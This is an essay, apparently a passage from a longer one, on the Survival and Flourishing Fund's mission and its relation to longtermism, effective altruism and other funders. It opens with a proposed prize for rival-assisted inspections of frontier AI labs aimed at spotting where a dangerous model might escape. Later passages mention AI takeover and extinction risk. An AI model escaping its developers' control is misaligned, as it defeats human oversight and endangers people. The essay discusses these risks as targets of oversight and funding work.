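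杨 (2026) reports in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* that the ISPA prize is for organisations outside government. An independent organisation with expertise in auditing AI would start each inspection and supervise it on the public's behalf. It would hire a rival of the inspected company as a contractor to supply expert staff, computing power and AI tools. The inspected company would have to agree to the inspection. If two companies inspected each other, the same three roles would apply in each direction.

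A rival's engineers probably know better than most outsiders where a dangerous model might escape. But they might also learn trade secrets or have an interest in making a competitor look careless, so the supervisor would have to decide what they could see and check what they reported. The supervisor's independence also matters because Tallinn has invested in Anthropic, one of the companies that might take part.

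The prize is closely tied to what SFF's organisers mean by survival, because a model that escaped from its developers could start the replacement the organisers fear. It also shows a limit of the ordinary grant rounds, in which Recommenders can only choose among projects that somebody has proposed. No single charity can propose an inspection on behalf of two competing companies unless both agree.

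## How does the mission compare with longtermism and effective altruism?

SFF's mission sounds a lot like longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. SFF also shares people, methods and grantees with effective altruism, the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the ways to help others that do the most good, and acting on them. But longtermists and effective altruists make claims that SFF doesn't, and you could support SFF's mission while rejecting both longtermism and effective altruism.

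### Strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the most ambitious version of longtermism. They argue that effects on the far future, roughly everything more than a hundred years away, are the most important feature of our actions today. They claim that in the biggest decisions, such as how a society spends its money or which career someone chooses, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good after the next hundred years than during them.

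Their argument depends on how many lives are at stake. They think a reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10<sup>24</sup>, because humanity might spread through the galaxy and computers might one day run conscious minds. They also try a far more cautious figure of 10<sup>14</sup> (a hundred trillion), which assumes that we never leave Earth or create digital minds.

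Greaves and MacAskill then compare ways of spending $100. Bednets that protect people from malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as human extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove 1% of that risk, lowering it by 0.001 percentage points. Even on the cautious figure, this is worth a billion lives, or 100 lives for every $100, which is 4,000 times as many as bednets save.

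Their other examples beat bednets only if the future holds more people than the cautious figure assumes. On that figure, $100 spent on healthcare systems to prevent pandemics saves about 0.02 lives, slightly fewer than $100 spent on bednets, and $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003.

SFF makes no such comparison. It wants sentient life to survive and flourish in the long term, but its 2026 call does not rank this above every other aim or specify how long "long-term" is. Someone could support much of its work without caring about the far future. Suppose an AI catastrophe would come soon and kill all eight billion people alive now. If we count only those people and otherwise keep the same assumptions about AI, $1 billion would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, and bednets would be the better buy. But those assumptions include a risk of 0.1%, which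 Greaves and MacAskill chose as a very low estimate. If the risk were 1%, saving a life would cost $1,250, and work on AI would be a better buy than bednets. Tallinn fears that humans could die out within a few years, so he doesn't need longtermism to justify his giving.

Greaves and MacAskill also define humanity's survival more loosely. They count as "human" any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. If people gradually gave way to conscious AI systems that we regarded as our descendants, humanity would still exist in their sense. The organisers of SFF's self-enhancement round, who don't want AI to replace the human species, would presumably disagree.

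Greaves and MacAskill argue that we ought to choose what is best for the far future even if we believe in rights as well as good consequences. This claim relies on the Stakes Principle, which holds that when enough value is at stake, rights and personal freedoms become insignificant and we should do whatever is best. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen finds strong grounds for rejecting the principle. Suppose a government could lower the risk of extinction by one in a million by jailing a thousand innocent researchers. With 10<sup>14</sup> lives at stake, the benefit is worth a hundred million lives, so under the principle, it seems the government should jail them. SFF wants people to live without fear of arbitrary interference, so it has a reason to side with Mogensen.

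### Effective altruism

Effective altruists don't have to focus on any particular period. *Effective altruism in depth*, on the movement's website, gives the aim as finding "the best ways to do good" and putting the findings into practice. People in the movement usually look for problems that are large in scale, tractable (more effort would bring progress) and neglected (few others are working on them). For example, the US spends about $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics and $280 billion on counterterrorism, although COVID-19 alone has killed more than 21 million people and terrorists have killed around 500,000 in fifty years.

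*The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) describes effective altruists more exactly, as people who try to maximise the good they do "with a given unit of resources". Their working assumption is that the good is wellbeing and that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. The maximising applies only to what a person has decided to give. Someone who gives 1% of her income as effectively as she can is practising effective altruism, even if she could easily afford 20%.

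| | Strong longtermism | Effective altruism | SFF's mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests count? | All sentient beings, including possible digital minds | Everyone's equally, including animals and future generations | Those of sentient life, or of humanity in the older wording, with no stated weights |
| Over what period? | Mostly more than 100 years from now | Any | "Long-term", with no stated length |
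| Must we do the most good? | Yes, at least in the most important decisions | It is the aim for whatever resources people give, but not a duty | SFF doesn't say |
| How do supporters choose causes? | By expected effect on the far future | By scale, neglectedness and tractability | Through the Funder's priorities, the organisers' themes and the judgement of Speculators and Recommenders |

SFF's climate round shows how its choice of causes differs from effective altruism's. In its 2026 call, SFF gives reasons for caring about climate change but doesn't discuss how much money other donors already give. It looks for work that its earlier rounds may have missed, but a cause that is new to SFF can already get billions of dollars from others. Recommenders may well consider neglectedness when they estimate what an extra dollar would achieve, but the call doesn't require them to.

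### What if survival matters less than flourishing?

Longtermists disagree about whether to work on making sure there is a future or on making it a good one. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) compares these aims with a simple model:

value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the probability that we avoid an existential catastrophe this century. F is the expected value of the future if we avoid one, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Forethought defines the best feasible future as one better than 99.99% of the possibilities, weighted by how likely you think they are.

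Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The losses from each problem are:

- **Poor flourishing:** 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This is what we would gain by making every future in which we survive as good as the best feasible one.
- **Not surviving:** 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. This is what we would gain by making survival certain while leaving the quality of the future alone.

So poor flourishing is 36 times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving. Making survival certain would gain us little because it would mostly make a mediocre future more likely.

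The ratio is very sensitive to the inputs. Forethought gets 1.9 if S is 65% and F is 50%, but 9,801 if S is 99% and F is 1%. The two problems are equally large whenever S and F are equal, so even someone who gave humanity a 10% chance of surviving would have no reason to think survival the larger problem if she also thought F was 10%.

The main objection to these inputs is that 10% may be far too low for F. Nobody can measure F, and its value depends on how good the best feasible future would be. A free and peaceful world in which nobody is poor or ill would score almost nothing if a civilisation spread across the galaxy would be a million times better, but it might score 90% if that civilisation would be only slightly better. With F at 90% and S still at 80%, the loss from poor flourishing is 0.08 and the loss from not surviving is 0.18, so survival becomes the larger problem.

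Forethought replies that we are probably far from the best feasible future, a claim it defends in two companion essays, and that its illustrative numbers are reasonable or even conservative. This will not persuade someone who thinks a decent world captures most of what matters.

Even if flourishing is the larger problem, we might not be able to do much about it. Forethought expects that if its case fails, this will probably be why. A single foundation can pay for protective equipment against a pandemic, but giving rights to AI systems takes new laws and perhaps treaties. The work could also take too long, and Forethought thinks the work looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away.

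Forethought answers that preventing an AI takeover also looked intractable a decade ago, until people did the early research and founded organisations that could use the money. This is encouraging, but we are likely to remember the fields that succeeded better than the ones that never got anywhere. Forethought's rough guess is that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two roughly cancel out. It concludes only that flourishing is at least in the same range of priority as survival.

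Forethought has another argument that could matter for a fund concerned with both survival and flourishing. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%, while in the badly run world F is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average F is 10%. But if you prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that you are in the badly run world, so the future you have saved is worth on average only 1.9% of the best feasible one. Forethought acknowledges arguments in the other direction. SFF would probably agree, though, that badly run worlds are more dangerous, since it regards freedom and fairness as a way to reduce future risks.

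SFF has not adopted this model, even though its name contains both of the model's terms and it recommended a grant to Forethought in 2025. Each Recommender estimates the value of grants in their own way, and nobody has to supply a figure for S or F. The two organisations seem to mean different things by survival. Forethought thinks that if humans died out but other species did not, one of those species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. A pandemic that killed every person might therefore not count as a failure to survive, though SFF's organisers would surely count it as one.

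### Two other funders

EA Funds, a grantmaking programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism, used to run a Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* reports that EA Funds then closed it and launched a Transformative AI Fund in August 2026. Transformative AI means AI that could change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

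In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund's former head gives practical reasons for the change: the managers had other valuable work to do, some of their favourite grants were legally awkward for the Centre, and a new team should build its own reputation. These reasons don't include EA Funds giving up on longtermism, though the new name might suggest it. The old fund had a broadly longtermist remit, but it had already been working mostly on AI risk in its last few years.

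EA Funds' new *Transformative AI Fund* has a narrower purpose than SFF's mission. Its stated primary focus is "reducing global catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". It is also open to work on flourishing futures and on whether AI systems could be sentient, but EA Funds expects this to be a small minority of grants. It supports work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI. If AI proved disappointing, the new fund would lose its purpose, while SFF could keep funding animal welfare and pandemic prevention under the same mission.

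Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has directed more than $5 billion in grants since 2014. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it gives its mission as "to help others as much as we can with the resources available to us", which is almost MacAskill's definition of effective altruism. Unlike SFF, which names the outcome it wants without promising to do as much good as possible, Coefficient Giving sets a standard for choosing among causes and doesn't name any.

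The difference affects what each funder can easily justify. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* explains why it took up lead poisoning, which kills over 1.5 million people a year but attracted only $10–15 million in annual philanthropic funding. After researchers found lead in turmeric in Bangladesh and the authorities acted, lead levels in people's blood fell by about 30%. This work clearly fits Coefficient's mission. SFF, unlike Coefficient, would have to explain how reducing lead exposure contributes to the *long-term* flourishing of sentient life, which it might be able to do because lead damages children's brains.

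The money behind these funders overlaps more than their missions do. Coefficient's main partner has been Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz also supplied much of the money for SFF's 2026 Main Round. The old Long-Term Future Fund is sending most of its last $3.7 million or so to existing applicants and longtermist projects, primarily through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka recently started. Lightcone Commons uses SFF's S-Process, and Tallinn and Moskovitz are both funding its first round.

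### Does SFF belong to effective altruism?

Many people connected with the fund have also been involved in effective altruism. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names Benjamin Todd as a Main Track Recommender. Todd was among the seventeen people involved in choosing the name "effective altruism" in 2011. Nate Soares, a Recommender in 2025, endorsed the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition of the term. According to MacAskill, so did the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. Habryka was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund.

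SFF also funds the effective altruism movement directly. It lists $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2025 and $12,000 for the Centre's AI events team in 2026. It also lists $885,000 for the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research in 2026, including a matching pledge. The two 2026 grants to organisations with effective altruism in their names come to about 1.4% of the Main Round. This share understates the connection, because effective altruists work at many other grantees, but it suggests that building the movement is not one of SFF's main purposes.

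SFF and effective altruists also share a vocabulary. Both talk about existential risk and the value of an extra dollar, and SFF and Coefficient Giving both describe their approach as hits-based giving.

On the other hand, SFF's 2026 call names neither effective altruism nor longtermism, and the reasons it gives are freedom, fairness, compassion and justice. The omission is weak evidence of a difference, since SFF could have left the names out simply to attract a wider range of applicants. The reasons are stronger evidence, because someone can want children in poor countries to have fair life chances without believing that we should compare this with every other use of the money and choose the best.

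Whether SFF counts as part of effective altruism also depends on how strictly we define the movement. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, anybody who applies the movement's principles to help others better is taking part. The principles are to take differences of scale seriously, be impartial, seek the truth with an open mind, and recognise tradeoffs. The S-Process does well on scale and tradeoffs, since Recommenders have to compare what each extra dollar would do. SFF's impartiality is less clear. An impartial person gives no extra weight to beings just because they resemble us, yet SFF's organisers oppose AI replacing us, apparently even if the AI systems would be happier.

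MacAskill's definition is harder for SFF to meet. Maximising is central to every definition of effective altruism that he discusses, and SFF doesn't commit itself to doing the most good. SFF also seems to value freedom for its own sake as well as for the wellbeing it brings, but that alone would not exclude it, because MacAskill makes the focus on wellbeing only tentative.

SFF is close to the effective altruism movement. Its Recommenders include effective altruists and are free to act like them, but people who reject the movement's main idea can work within the same mission, so I would not call SFF an effective altruist fund based on its mission.

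### Do such missions neglect people alive today?

The best-known critics of this family of ideas are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the race to build human-level AI grew out of seven related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They say people in these movements put speculative futures before present harms. They also argue that companies exploit data labellers and release biased systems that hurt marginalised groups, while talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps those companies avoid accountability. Gebru and Torres would rather people built systems for specific purposes, which engineers can test properly.

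In a related complaint, *Against Longtermism* quotes Greaves and MacAskill as treating short-run effects as little more than "tie-breakers", and concludes that for strong longtermists the far future is "the only thing we should think about". The "tie-breakers" quotation comes from an earlier version of their paper. In the 2021 version, they deny that near-future benefits are small in absolute terms, and claim only that far-future benefits are many times larger. But this change does little for people who need help now, because a donor who accepts the comparison will still spend her money elsewhere.

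A better reply is that extinction would harm people alive today. If AI kills everyone in 2032, its victims will include the data workers and marginalised groups whom Gebru and Torres want to protect. By the earlier calculation, even a 1% risk could make preventing extinction a better use of money than bednets, without counting future people. A donor can accept this and still think biased AI systems are a serious injustice.

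The reply depends on the estimates behind it. If the risk is one in a million, or if nothing we fund would reduce it, then Gebru and Torres are right that the money should go to people we know how to help. The reply also defends work on survival much better than work on flourishing in the distant future, because failing to plan how to share out other galaxies won't harm anyone alive today.

Gebru and Torres also trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, and SFF's self-enhancement round would probably worry them because it aims to make people more intelligent. SFF writes of people enhancing themselves "at will", which is very different from a state deciding who may have children. But free choices can still put pressure on other people. If most applicants for a job had paid to enhance their memories, someone who preferred not to might struggle to get hired.

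They also object that the pursuit of human-level AI centralises power, and the argument about extinction doesn't address this objection. A donor could be right about the danger and still have too much say over how the world responds. Two men supplied essentially all the money in SFF's 2026 Main Round.
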